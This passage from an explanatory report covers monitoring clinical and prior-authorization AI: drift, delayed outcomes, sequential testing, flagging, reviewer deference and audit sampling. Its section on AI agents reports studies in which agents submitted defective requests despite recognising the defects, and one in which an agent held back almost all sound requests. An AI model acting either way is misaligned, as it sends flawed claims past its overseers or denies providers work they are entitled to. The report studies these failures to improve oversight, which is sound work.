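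Kopanitsa also looked for signs of the decline that don't depend on outcomes. Calibration was worse in months when more input fields were blank or data arrived later. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in blank fields was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. Changes in patient demographics had almost no association with the slope. Blank fields increased most among recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed, so the model often had less information than it did before launch.

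This supports counting blank fields every day as part of automatic anomaly detection, but it doesn't prove that blank fields caused the decline. Each system supplied at most 24 monthly values, and two measures that both worsen over two years can appear related by coincidence. The study also excluded systems that staff retrained or adjusted often, so it shows what happens to models that are rarely or never updated. The drift may be much larger or smaller at other organizations.

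### Delayed outcomes and outcomes that treatment changes

The delay before an outcome is known depends on the task. In Kopanitsa's study, staff could confirm a transfer to intensive care in 1 to 3 days, sepsis in 3 to 14 days, and a clinic diagnosis in 2 to 8 weeks. For systems that screen for diabetic eye disease, it can take months to learn what happened to the patients they refer.

Measuring accuracy using only the outcomes that have already arrived can be worse than waiting. Suppose a model predicts complications within 30 days, and 120 of 1,000 patients will have one, half of them in the first ten days. On day 10, staff know of 60 complications. If they count everyone else as free of complications, they get a rate of 6% instead of 12%, and a well-calibrated model seems to predict twice as many events as occur. Staff can avoid this by including only patients whose 30 days are over, but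 then they can only assess predictions made at least 30 days ago.

A system can also change the outcome that staff later use to judge it. Suppose a sepsis model estimates a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without treatment. The alerts lead doctors to give antibiotics early, which prevents 20 cases. The records then show sepsis in only 20 of the 100 patients, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If developers retrain it on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk. Dolin and colleagues give a similar example, in which extra care prevents readmissions and the model then assigns those patients a lower risk.

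The effect can also go the other way. System A predicted transfer to intensive care, and ward teams reviewed a list of the patients with high scores. If a high score makes a team more likely to transfer a patient, the prediction helps cause the transfer, and the model looks more accurate than it is.

Such effects might explain part of the drift in Kopanitsa's study, which didn't model them. The slope fell most in Systems A and B, the two that prompted staff to act, and preventing events among the highest-scoring patients would lower the slope. But the outcome rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% in System A and between 6.4% and 7.0% in System B, so large-scale prevention is unlikely.

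Before release, a hospital can run a new model in silent mode, where doctors don't see its predictions and so can't act on them. This lets the hospital compare the predictions with outcomes the model hasn't influenced. It loses that comparison once doctors start to see the output. After that, it could withhold the output for a small random group of patients, but this raises an ethical problem if the alerts help.

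The patient's health is a poor guide to whether a payer's decision was correct. If the payer refuses a scan, nobody learns what it would have shown, and even if an approved scan finds nothing, the request may still have met the criteria. The payer needs someone to compare the request with the policy again, which happens without extra effort mainly during appeals.

### Appeals as evidence

Combining the inspector general's figures on Medicare Advantage denials and appeals, given earlier, shows how many denials ended in reversal and how many could have been wrong:

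| Type of facility | Denials reversed, per 100 requests | Denials reversed, share of all denials | Share of denials that were wrong if every uncontested one was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 2 | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 7 | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 8 | 13% | 77% |

Although 95% of skilled nursing appeals succeeded, skilled nursing had the fewest reversals per 100 requests, because insurers denied few requests and patients appealed few of the denials. The true error rate is very uncertain, as the last two columns show. If each reversal corrected a mistake, between 17% and 99% of the skilled nursing denials were wrong. Even the lower figure may be too high if insurers reversed some sound denials to avoid an independent review.

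The number of reversals can also change when accuracy doesn't. If a patients' organization starts helping people appeal and the share of denials they contest doubles, reversals double too, provided appeals succeed at the same rate.

Appeals do not reveal wrong approvals. They also miss requests that the software should have approved but sent to a reviewer, if the reviewer then approved them. MACPAC's interviewees reported that tools never deny a request for lack of medical necessity. Where that is true, an appeal against such a denial mainly tests the reviewer's decision.

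The reasons for reversals are more useful than the reversal rate. If a payer has cut its physiotherapy requirement from six weeks to four but its reviewers still use the old handbook, they will deny requests for patients who have completed five weeks. An appeal reviewer who applies the current policy will reverse those denials. Ten reversals on the same criterion in a month would point to an outdated rule, even if the total number of reversals were normal.

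### False alarms from repeated tests

Once correct answers start to arrive, staff can test every week whether accuracy has fallen. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Staff would get an average of 2.6 false alarms a year for each measure they test, or about one a week with 20 measures.

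Many monitoring programs test a moving window, such as the latest 200 cases, after every new case. Consecutive windows overlap, so the tests aren't independent, but the chance of at least one false alarm still grows with repeated testing. *Who Drifted* (2026) tried this method on two datasets used to evaluate language models. The method raised false alarms in 75% of the streams with no change on one dataset and 67% on the other. In the streams with a real change, some alarms that looked like correct detections came before the change.

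The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which sets the level for each of 52 tests at about 0.1%. This makes each test much less sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, a test needs about 250 cases with known correct answers at the 5% level and about 600 at the 0.1% level. The correction also covers only the planned 52 tests, while a hospital may use the system for many years. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any ordinary test that staff repeat without limit will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model.

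An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff look at the results. It works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose a payer's software normally gets 8% of requests wrong, and the payer wants to know if this doubles to 16%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates the score whenever it learns a correct answer:

- if the software was wrong, it multiplies the score by 0.16/0.08 = 2
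- if the software was right, it multiplies the score by 0.84/0.92 ≈ 0.913

If the error rate is still 8%, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 2 + 0.92 × 0.913 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%. *Advanced Tutorial* (Li, Berisha and Dasarathy, 2025) uses the same principle for a test that compares two groups. If the error rate is 16% from the start, the score reaches 20 after the correct answers for roughly 90 cases have arrived.

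This simple version is slow to detect a late rise in errors because the score shrinks while the software works well. If the error rate doubles only after 500 answers, the payer needs about 500 more to raise the alarm. The payer can prevent this delay by never letting the score fall below 1, which turns the method into a CUSUM. This restores a quick response but gives up the lifetime guarantee, so false alarms will eventually occur.

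Farran developed an anytime-valid test for calibration that also estimates when the change began. On simulated data, it detected changes about as often as the best existing methods, but it took much longer when the change affected only some cases. In *Who Drifted*, an anytime-valid test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams and detected between 83% and 100% of the changes.

These guarantees fail if the data don't meet the test's assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied such methods to real streams of forecasts. A related type of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs, at every threshold tested, and the automatic response to the alarms made the results worse. The paper recommends first counting how many alarms a method raises on fault-free data. A hospital could do this with records from a period that staff have already checked.

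### Monitoring as a set of formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests should replace the occasional manual checks that many clinical AI systems now get. They would first test whether the data have drifted in the ways described earlier, and then whether the model performs worse. They propose three tests for performance, in which M₀ is the model's accuracy, or another performance measure, before deployment and M₁ is the same measure now.

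| Test | Raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that |
|---|---|
| Change from the baseline | M₀ − M₁ is greater than a tolerated loss |
| Minimum standard | M₁ is below a fixed minimum |
| Pattern of errors | The model now makes its errors on different kinds of patients |

A hospital should set both a maximum loss from baseline and a fixed minimum accuracy. If it only limits the loss to three percentage points and resets the baseline after each yearly update, accuracy could fall from 92% to 83% in three years without breaching the limit. A fixed minimum of 90% would reveal the decline.

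The third test can detect a fault that an average hides. Suppose a model used to be wrong for 8% of all patients and is now wrong for 5% of patients under 65 and 20% of older ones, who make up a fifth of the total. The overall error rate is still 8%. To test for this, analysts can mix the old and new cases, split them at random into two groups 1,000 times, and measure the difference between the groups each time. If fewer than 5% of the random splits differ as much as the real periods do, the test raises an alarm.

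Each test keeps the false alarm rate at or below a level the hospital sets in advance, such as 5%. The chance of missing a real decline depends on how many cases have a known correct answer. Dolin and colleagues suggest that the baseline test is particularly useful for demonstrating that performance has held up, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of that. With 50 such cases, a test against a 90% minimum would miss a fall to 85% about four times in five. To demonstrate good performance, the hospital should reverse the test and assume the model has become worse until the data show otherwise.

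The guarantee also assumes that the cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, which is often untrue of hospital data. In Kopanitsa's study, the deterioration model made 1.24 million predictions for 105,000 patients, about 12 each, and predictions for the same patient are usually right or wrong together. Staff who treat them as independent will get too many false alarms. Using one prediction per patient helps, though patients on the same ward or in the same epidemic can still resemble each other. Dolin and colleagues criticise conformal prediction, a rival approach, because time, site and treatment create such links between patients. The objection applies equally to their own tests, and they leave methods for linked cases to future work.

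The paper gives no figure for how many correct answers a hospital needs, and lists the shortage of them as an open problem. A standard formula gives an idea of the scale. These figures are for a single test of a 90% minimum, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the decline:

| True accuracy | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 88% | about 1,500 |

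Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the condition. In Kopanitsa's study, about 6.7% of the sepsis model's cases had sepsis, so finding 250 patients with sepsis would take about 3,700 patients in total.

Dolin and colleagues suggest that a hospital can manage with fewer confirmed outcomes by using a substitute that arrives sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, or a billing code. But substitutes can drift too. For example, a new billing rule could change the codes without any change in the patients.

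The hospital can also choose which cases to check instead of picking them at random. In *A label-efficient two-sample test* (2021), Li, Dasarathy and colleagues label a small random sample, then use it to select the most informative further cases. Their test detected real differences more often than one that labelled cases at random, while still controlling the rate of false alarms. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) adapts the idea to labels that analysts request over time, up to a fixed number.

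These savings may not carry over to monitoring, because the hard-to-get label in these tests is the group a case belongs to. In an example from the 2025 tutorial, researchers test whether smartphone measurements such as typing speed differ between people with and without brain amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. Finding out who has amyloid takes an expensive scan. In monitoring, the groups are cases before and after deployment, which the dates in the record already separate, and the outcome is the hard part to get. Until researchers show how much the method saves in monitoring, a hospital should plan for ordinary sample sizes. If it gets 50 usable outcomes a week and each takes eight weeks to arrive, it needs about 13 weeks to collect the 250 outcomes that would reveal a fall to 85%.

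## Manual review of flagged cases

When the software gets a patient's request wrong, an outcome that arrives eight weeks later is too late to help that patient. Staff who review flagged cases can catch the error before the decision takes effect, but only if the wrong answers are among those flagged and the reviewers correct them.

### How software flags a case

The simplest flags are fixed checks for missing or impossible data. Arora and Liu (2026), in *AutoOnboarder*, built 23 kinds of defect into invented patient records to test AI agents that request genetic sequencing. Their list could double as a set of flagging rules, though some of the defects take more than a fixed check to find:

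| Type of defect | Examples | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty data | A sample dated before the patient's birth, a missing provider number, two patients with the same name | A fixed rule |
| Contradiction | The recorded sex differs from the sex in the clinical note | Compare the note with the structured fields |
| No clinical need | An earlier test has already found the cause of the illness | Read the note with some medical knowledge |

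Faulty data accounted for 53 of the 141 defective records in their test, so fixed rules alone could have flagged about 38%.

A request is also flagged if it doesn't meet a criterion. This works only while the rule is up to date, because an outdated rule can approve requests that no longer qualify.

Predictive models can flag cases where their confidence is low. If a model approves requests that score at least 0.80, the payer might send those between 0.80 and 0.90 to a reviewer, but wrong approvals that score above 0.90 would still go through. For a language model, staff can flag cases where repeated runs disagree, but χ-Bench showed that this misses errors the model makes in every run.

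### Five models that check a sixth

Another approach is to give the same case to several models and flag it if they disagree. This suits commercial products, because a hospital can see their answers but not how they work. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on software that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model consists of five submodels with different designs, all trained for the same task. Each gives its own yes or no, and the share that agree with the software indicates how far a radiologist should trust the software's answer.

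The team set a different threshold for each answer. If the main model reports bleeding, the system flags the scan when at least three submodels disagree. If it reports no bleeding, all five have to disagree. On 2,919 scans, an FDA-cleared product and the submodels gave these results:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five submodels agree | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
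| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

When the product made an error, at least one submodel disagreed with it 77% of the time. But a hospital that flagged every disagreement would have to review 45% of the scans, so the team required more submodels to disagree before flagging a scan.

In most of the 138 cases that all six models got wrong, the scan showed very faint bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding. The paper's accuracy figures imply that 117 of the 138 were missed bleeds. The models' errors aren't independent despite their different designs, because a faint bleed is hard for all of them to detect.

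The benefit also depends on how common bleeding is. The team recalculated the results for rates of 30%, 15% and 5%, roughly the rates among their hospital's emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients, respectively. Flags on positive results were worthwhile at every rate. At 5%, the flags raised the accuracy of those results by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on 0.14% of scans.

For negative results at the 5% rate, accuracy rose by only 0.41% and false alarms affected 1.4% of scans. That is roughly four missed bleeds found and 14 unnecessary second looks per 1,000 scans. Fang and colleagues conclude that such flags aren't worth the burden, but some hospitals might accept that trade-off.

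These gains assume that the radiologist corrects every flagged error. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add in a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that the method's performance differed by gender, age and race. A hospital would also need labelled scans to train new submodels for each task.

A payer could compare two language models in the same way. Flagging every disagreement would expose all their errors if the models never got the same request wrong, as in the earlier example, but none if they both got the same requests wrong.

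### From the flag to a recorded decision

The type of flag should determine who receives the case. Clerical staff can ask the provider for a missing date, but a clinician must review doubts about medical need. States and plans told MACPAC that automation helps them send each request to someone with the right expertise, such as a pharmacist for a drug request.

The reviewer needs the reason for the flag, the criterion in force and the original documents. Some states use generative AI to turn free text into structured data for reviewers. If the software misreads "six sessions of physiotherapy" as "six weeks", a reviewer who sees only the extracted field will repeat the mistake.

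The reviewer can then approve the request, approve part of it, refuse it or ask for more information. The record should contain both the software's answer and the reviewer's, with a reason for any difference. A reviewer may overrule the software because it misread a note, because the provider has since sent another document, or because the patient deserves an exception. Only a misread note is a software error, so a payer that counts all three together will misjudge the software's accuracy.

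Standard interfaces may not carry information about human review. *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?* (2023) found that an early design for electronic prior authorization didn't document the payer's human review.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter record for actions that are hard to undo. The record stores the evidence the reviewer saw, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the policy version, the time and the decision. Before acting, a separate program checks that the record covers that exact action under the policy version in force when the process began. Only this program holds the password or key needed to act. A payer could use this design to stop its software from sending a denial letter that no clinician has approved.

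The design also lets the software apply an earlier approval to a new case only if the relevant facts match exactly and the policy version is the same. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea by replaying 271,035 past records from code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that a system can build such records, but not how well they would work at a payer.

### How many reviewers the queue needs

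Suppose a payer's software handles 10,000 requests a month and gets 200 wrong. Its flags catch 70% of the wrong answers and also mark 10% of the right ones. The monthly queue is

0.70 × 200 + 0.10 × 9,800 = 140 + 980 = 1,120 cases

Of these, 12.5% are wrong, compared with 2% of all requests. At 12 minutes each, they take 224 hours, and 60 errors pass unflagged.

A lower threshold for flagging catches more errors but also marks more correct answers. The first and last rows of this table use invented catch rates to show the effect:

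| Flags catch | Also mark | Queue | Share wrong | Hours | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of errors | 4% of right answers | 492 | 20% | 98 | 100 |
| 70% of errors | 10% of right answers | 1,120 | 12.5% | 224 | 60 |
| 85% of errors | 25% of right answers | 2,620 | 6.5% | 524 | 30 |

Each additional error takes more work to find. In the first row, reviewers spend about one hour per error. In the second, they find 40 more errors at about three hours each, and in the third, another 30 at ten hours each. The payer has to decide whether preventing one more wrong decision is worth ten hours of a clinician's time. It may be for a cancer drug, but for a routine scan those hours might do more good elsewhere.

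Two reviewers who each spend 130 hours a month on cases can handle 1,300, which is enough for the middle setting. If a new order form stops sending the number of weeks of physiotherapy, and 400 more requests a month arrive with that field blank, reviewers receive 1,520 cases a month and the backlog grows by 220 a month. During the second month, the backlog passes 300 cases, about a week's work. If reviewers take cases in order, new ones then wait longer than the seven days Medicaid managed care plans are now allowed for a decision.

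The best remedy is to repair the form. Until then, the payer can hire temporary reviewers or put urgent requests first. It could also raise the threshold for flagging, which would shorten the queue but let more errors through, or give reviewers less time per case, which may affect how much they rely on the software. Accepting the software's answer in cases reviewers can't get to is risky, because even with the extra 400 cases, a flagged answer is more than four times as likely to be wrong as the average one.

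### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 pathology professionals, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

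AI assistance reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Participants switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, going from wrong to right in 29 and from right to wrong in 38.

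The 38 harmful switches are 7% of all assisted assessments. This understates how often bad advice led participants to abandon a correct answer, because the total includes cases where the AI was right and cases where the participant was wrong from the start. But some participants would probably have changed their answers on a second look anyway, and the experiment had no group that judged the images twice without the AI.

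Harmful switches were equally common with and without the ten-second limit, at 19 in each condition, but the resulting estimates were further off under the limit, by 28 points on average instead of 19. Participants also relied more on the AI under the limit. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's answer had a weight of 0.48 and their own earlier estimate 0.50, compared with 0.41 and 0.57 without the limit. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. A payer that shortens each review to handle a growing queue may therefore cause reviewers to defer more to the software.

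Older studies also found that people follow wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis in which faulty advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Black Box Warning* (2023) describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation. Doctors accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

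These rates may not apply to payers, whose reviewers mostly compare documents with written criteria. But any such failure reduces the benefit of flagging. In the staffing example, suppose reviewers correct 80% of the 140 wrong answers in the queue and wrongly overturn 2% of the 980 right ones. They fix 112 errors, miss 28 and introduce about 20. Adding the 60 errors that were never flagged leaves 108 wrong decisions. Review therefore reduces the number of errors by only 46%, from 200 to 108, even though 70% of the original errors were flagged.

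### What is known about review at insurers

The payers that MACPAC interviewed stressed that a person reviews every denial based on medical necessity, as some state laws require. The time reviewers spend on each case and the share of the software's recommendations they overrule would help show how much these reviews achieve. No interviewee reported having developed measures of how well automated tools perform. States can see what share of requests a plan denies, but they may not learn that the plan uses automation unless that share changes noticeably. The outside organizations that states hire to assess the plans don't have to judge whether denials were clinically appropriate.

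MACPAC also cites vendors' reports of a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. This figure measures how quickly an automated process can approve a request, not how long a clinician spends considering a denial.

The evidence that insurers have wrongly denied care is firm, but the evidence that automation contributed is weaker. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that Medicare Advantage plans had incorrectly denied some requests. The Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose as the company introduced automation, but this doesn't show that automation caused the rise. A patients' advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in one state's algorithm had led to denials for many people. This is one interviewee's account, though the error resembles those documented in hospitals. According to MACPAC, no study has compared the rate of wrongful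 denials with and without automation.

Newer allegations concern WISeR, a Medicare programme that uses AI to evaluate prior authorization requests for certain services, including an operation for spinal fractures. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for records about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages. EFF argues that the records show widespread delays and denials, and include reports of harm to patients. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, by KFF Health News, also describes problems with the programme.

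The published records include contracts, internal status reports and providers' complaints. A complaint is good evidence that a provider disagreed with a decision or waited a long time for it. Finding out whether the decision was wrong would require comparing the request with the coverage criteria. Attributing an error to automation bias would also require evidence of what the AI recommended and what the reviewer saw.

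### Agents that submit when they should stop

An AI agent that files requests for a provider has to flag its own cases: it should stop and tell a person if the patient's record is defective. *Hard to Halt* (Nie, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated payer website and 836 invented patient records, some sound and some defective. The agents had to request exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of a patient's DNA, or genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of it.

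Gemini 3 Pro completed 95% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94%, but both submitted nearly all of the defective requests. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did not submit 17% of them, but it completed only 56% of its tasks, so it may have left some of these unsubmitted because it failed to finish, rather than out of caution.

When the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro the defective records without a website to operate, it identified 91% of the problems. Nie and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise the defects but tends to submit the form anyway when working in a browser. A provider could therefore have a model check each record first and start the form-filling agent only if the record passes. The 91% figure covers only defective records, so the provider would still need to test how often the model wrongly flags records without defects.

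Arora and Liu, from the same laboratory, later found the opposite problem. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 180 records, of which 39 were sound, and it submitted only six requests. It held back all but one of the sound records and gave the correct reason for stopping on 64% of the defective ones. If staff had to handle the 174 requests it held back, the agent would save them almost no work.

Arora and Liu suspect that providers of commercial models change the models' behavior without announcing it. But Gemini 3.5 Flash is newer than the models in the first test, and the records had 23 kinds of defect instead of five. Either difference could also explain the result.

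An agent's instructions can greatly affect when it stops. Arora and Liu had a second AI rewrite GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions after seeing Luna's results on 20 practice cases. Luna then stopped for the correct reason on 77% of defective records, up from 6%.

The method was unreliable, however. In another version, the second AI could also replace the model and edit the program that connects the model to the browser. Three attempts from the same starting point produced agents that submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 sound requests. The best agent completed only ten forms without an error. After any change to an agent, staff therefore need to count both the defective requests it submits and the sound ones it holds back.

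### Keeping reviewers independent

One countermeasure is to have the reviewer read the documents and record a decision before seeing the software's answer. If the two differ, the reviewer looks again or passes the case to a colleague. The record shows who changed their decision and in which direction, so the payer can count helpful and harmful changes separately, as the pathology researchers did.

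Bad advice can still sway people who have first made their own judgement. The pathology participants had all judged the images alone two weeks earlier, and still gave the AI's answer almost as much weight as their own. A reviewer who has just made a decision and can still see it on the screen may be better at resisting bad advice, but the experiment didn't test this. The payer could also require a reviewer who changes a decision to name the document that justifies the change.

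Planted test cases measure how often reviewers notice the software's errors. Staff add invented requests to the queue, using ones where they know the right answer and the software gets it wrong. If a reviewer corrects 40 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. Reviewing 50 cases at 12 minutes each takes ten hours. Staff should also plant cases where the software is right, or reviewers may learn to overrule any case that looks planted.

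Such tests help the payer interpret how often reviewers overrule the software. In the staffing example, a perfect reviewer would overrule it in 12.5% of flagged cases. A reviewer who overrules it in only 3% may be accepting its answers without much checking, or may have received cases in which the software made unusually few errors. If the reviewer also misses most of the planted errors, too little checking is the more likely explanation.

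There is little evidence that such measures improve decisions. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI-assisted hiring, found that decision quality depended on how thoroughly people verified the AI's suggestions. It offers what it calls first evidence that both the organization of the work and the design of the software matter. Hiring decisions rarely have a single right answer, whereas a payer can compare most requests with written criteria. A payer could test one such measure by having half of its reviewers judge cases before seeing the software's answer and comparing how many planted errors each group corrects.

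## Periodic human audit of a sample

Appeals and reviews of flagged cases miss requests that the software wrongly approved without flagging them. An audit can find these errors because staff sample from all cases, including automatic approvals.

### What to compare each case with

If a payer raises its physiotherapy requirement from six weeks to eight but nobody updates the software's rule, the software will keep approving requests with six or seven weeks and flag none of them. An auditor who checks these approvals against the software's copy of the criteria will also find them correct. To find the error, the auditor needs the payer's published policy, in the edition in force on the date that governs the case.

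*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on clinical audits, calls this standard the governing policy. It can be a hospital protocol, a professional society's guideline or a payer's quality measure, and it sets the thresholds, time limits and exceptions for judging the record. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a design for billing checks that uses the date of the case to select the right edition of the standard.

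The same design allows four verdicts: supported, not supported, insufficient documentation and not evaluable. Auditors need the last two for cases they can't judge. If they sample 200 cases, find two errors and can't evaluate ten others, the error rate in the sample is between 1% and 6%. Leaving out the ten would assume that they resemble the rest, but cases with poor records may well contain more errors.

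The auditor should also have no stake in the result. In WISeR, the Medicare programme that uses AI to evaluate requests, companies can earn a share of the savings when they refuse a request that doesn't meet the coverage criteria. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS will regularly audit whether the companies' decisions follow those criteria, and it can reduce payments for inaccurate decisions. The document doesn't explain how CMS will choose which cases to audit. Refusals deserve close attention because the companies can profit from them, but an audit of refusals alone would miss every wrong approval.

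### How many cases to read

If a rule is wrong in a share p of cases, a randomly chosen case is right with probability 1 − p, and all n cases in a random sample are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When auditors find no errors in n cases, their confidence that the error rate is below p is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If auditors find no errors in 60 cases, they can be 95.4% confident (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) that the error rate is below 5%. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, they need 299 error-free cases. The number of error-free cases needed for 95% confidence is about 3/p, where p is the error-rate limit written as a decimal.

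Partners HealthCare used this formula to decide how many charts its staff should read while a new alert ran in silent mode. These rows come from its table:

| Error-free charts in a row | Confidence that the error rate is below 1% | Below 5% | Below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 65.1% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 78.5% | 95.8% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| 75 | 52.9% | 97.9% | 100.0% |

Partners applied the table to alerts that had fired, so the error rate here is the share of them that fired wrongly. A payer can apply the same table to automatic approvals.

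The 95.4% is the probability that a rule with an error rate of 5% would produce at least one error in 60 cases. It is not the probability that a rule's error rate is below 5%, which also depends on how common bad rules are. Suppose 90 of a payer's 100 rules have an error rate of 5% and the other ten are perfect. About four of the 90 will pass the audit by luck, along with the ten perfect ones, so roughly 29% of the rules that pass are faulty.

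Requiring a sample with no errors can also fail a rule that meets the 5% limit. A rule with a 1% error rate will show at least one error in 60 cases about 45% of the time. If auditors want to allow one error and keep 95% confidence in the 5% limit, they need 93 cases. They have to choose the sample size and the number of errors allowed in advance. If they restart the count after each error, even a rule that is wrong 5% of the time will eventually get 60 cases in a row right, after about 414 cases on average.

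The formula assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only 80%, then 60 cases with no noticed errors give 95.4% confidence that the error rate is at most 6.25%, instead of 5%.

### Combining the audit with the reviewed flags

A payer that already reviews its flagged cases only has to estimate the errors among the rest. In the earlier staffing example, the software flagged 1,120 of 10,000 requests, and 140 of those were wrong. Suppose auditors read a random 200 of the 8,880 unflagged cases and find two errors. The estimated total is

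140 + 8,880 × 2/200 = 140 + 88.8 ≈ 229 errors

This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two errors in the sample. The exact 95% interval for two errors in 200 cases is 0.12% to 3.57%, or between 11 and 317 errors among the unflagged cases and between 151 and 457 in total. The usual approximation, two standard errors either side of the estimate, gives a total of about 106 to 351. The lower end is impossible because staff have already found 142 errors. Analysts should therefore use the exact binomial method when errors are few.

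| Cases audited | Errors found | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of all 10,000, without using the flags | 4 | 200 | 55 to 504 |
| 200 unflagged, plus the reviewed flags | 2 | 229 | 151 to 457 |
| 800 unflagged, plus the reviewed flags | 8 | 229 | 178 to 314 |

Using the flags narrows the interval by about a third without adding review time. Auditing 800 cases instead of 200 narrows it further, by more than half, but at 12 minutes a case the work grows from 40 hours to 160.

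The payer can also use the audit to estimate the share of errors that the flags caught. The estimate is 61% (140 of 229), though the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 93%. The payer couldn't make this estimate by reviewing only the flagged cases.

The calculation assumes that the 140 errors are a complete count. If reviewers noticed only 112 of them, the estimate would fall to 201, and the software would look better because the reviewers had missed errors. Auditors should therefore also re-read some of the flagged cases after the reviewers have finished.

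### Rare and high-risk cases

A simple random sample contains few cases from small groups. If 300 of the 8,880 unflagged requests are for cancer drugs, a sample of 200 will include about seven of them, too few to say much about a group in which errors can do great harm. Auditors can sample such a group more heavily and then weight the results by group size. In this invented audit, they read 80 cancer drug requests and 120 others:

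| Group | Unflagged cases | Audited | Errors found | Weight per audited case | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 300 | 80 | 6 | 300/80 = 3.75 | 22.5 |
| All others | 8,580 | 120 | 1 | 8,580/120 = 71.5 | 71.5 |
| Total | 8,880 | 200 | 7 | | 94 |

Without the weights, seven errors in 200 cases would give an estimate of 311 errors among the unflagged requests, more than three times the weighted estimate. However, the weights make the overall estimate less precise, because a single error among the other requests adds 71.5 to the total, compared with 44.4 in a simple random sample of 200. In exchange, the payer gets a usable error rate for cancer drugs, 7.5%.

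### X-rays that no radiologist has read

Radiology departments face the same problem if AI reports some images by itself. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider letting AI issue the report when it finds a chest X-ray normal, which British rules don't currently allow. Hospitals usually check quality by looking for discrepancies between reports, but they can't do this when no radiologist reads the image. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that AI has called normal. They doubt that hospitals could rely on reports of harm instead, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices.

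The proposal doesn't give a sample size, but the sample could need to be large. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the AI detects 99% of those but reports only half of the other 7,000 as normal. These figures are within the range of the studies that Nash and colleagues cite. The AI then issues 3,530 normal reports, 30 of them wrong. If its sensitivity falls to 98%, it misses 60 abnormal X-rays, and the share of normal reports that are wrong rises from 0.8% to 1.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, radiologists would have to re-read roughly 1,000 of the X-rays that the AI reported as normal. A department could spread these over several months, or hospitals that use the same product could pool their results.

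Re-reading could also help radiologists, who may lose their sense of what normal looks like if they see only abnormal X-rays. Nash and colleagues suggest that including a random share of normal ones could help prevent this. But doctors have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. An old scar may count as normal in one study and abnormal in another, so a hospital has to define normal before its auditors can count errors.

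Laboratories already do something similar with cervical smears. US rules require them to re-examine at least 10% of the cases their screening staff read as negative. The sample must include random cases and cases from patients at above-average risk of cervical cancer, and the staff shouldn't know in advance which slides a colleague will check.

### When auditors disagree

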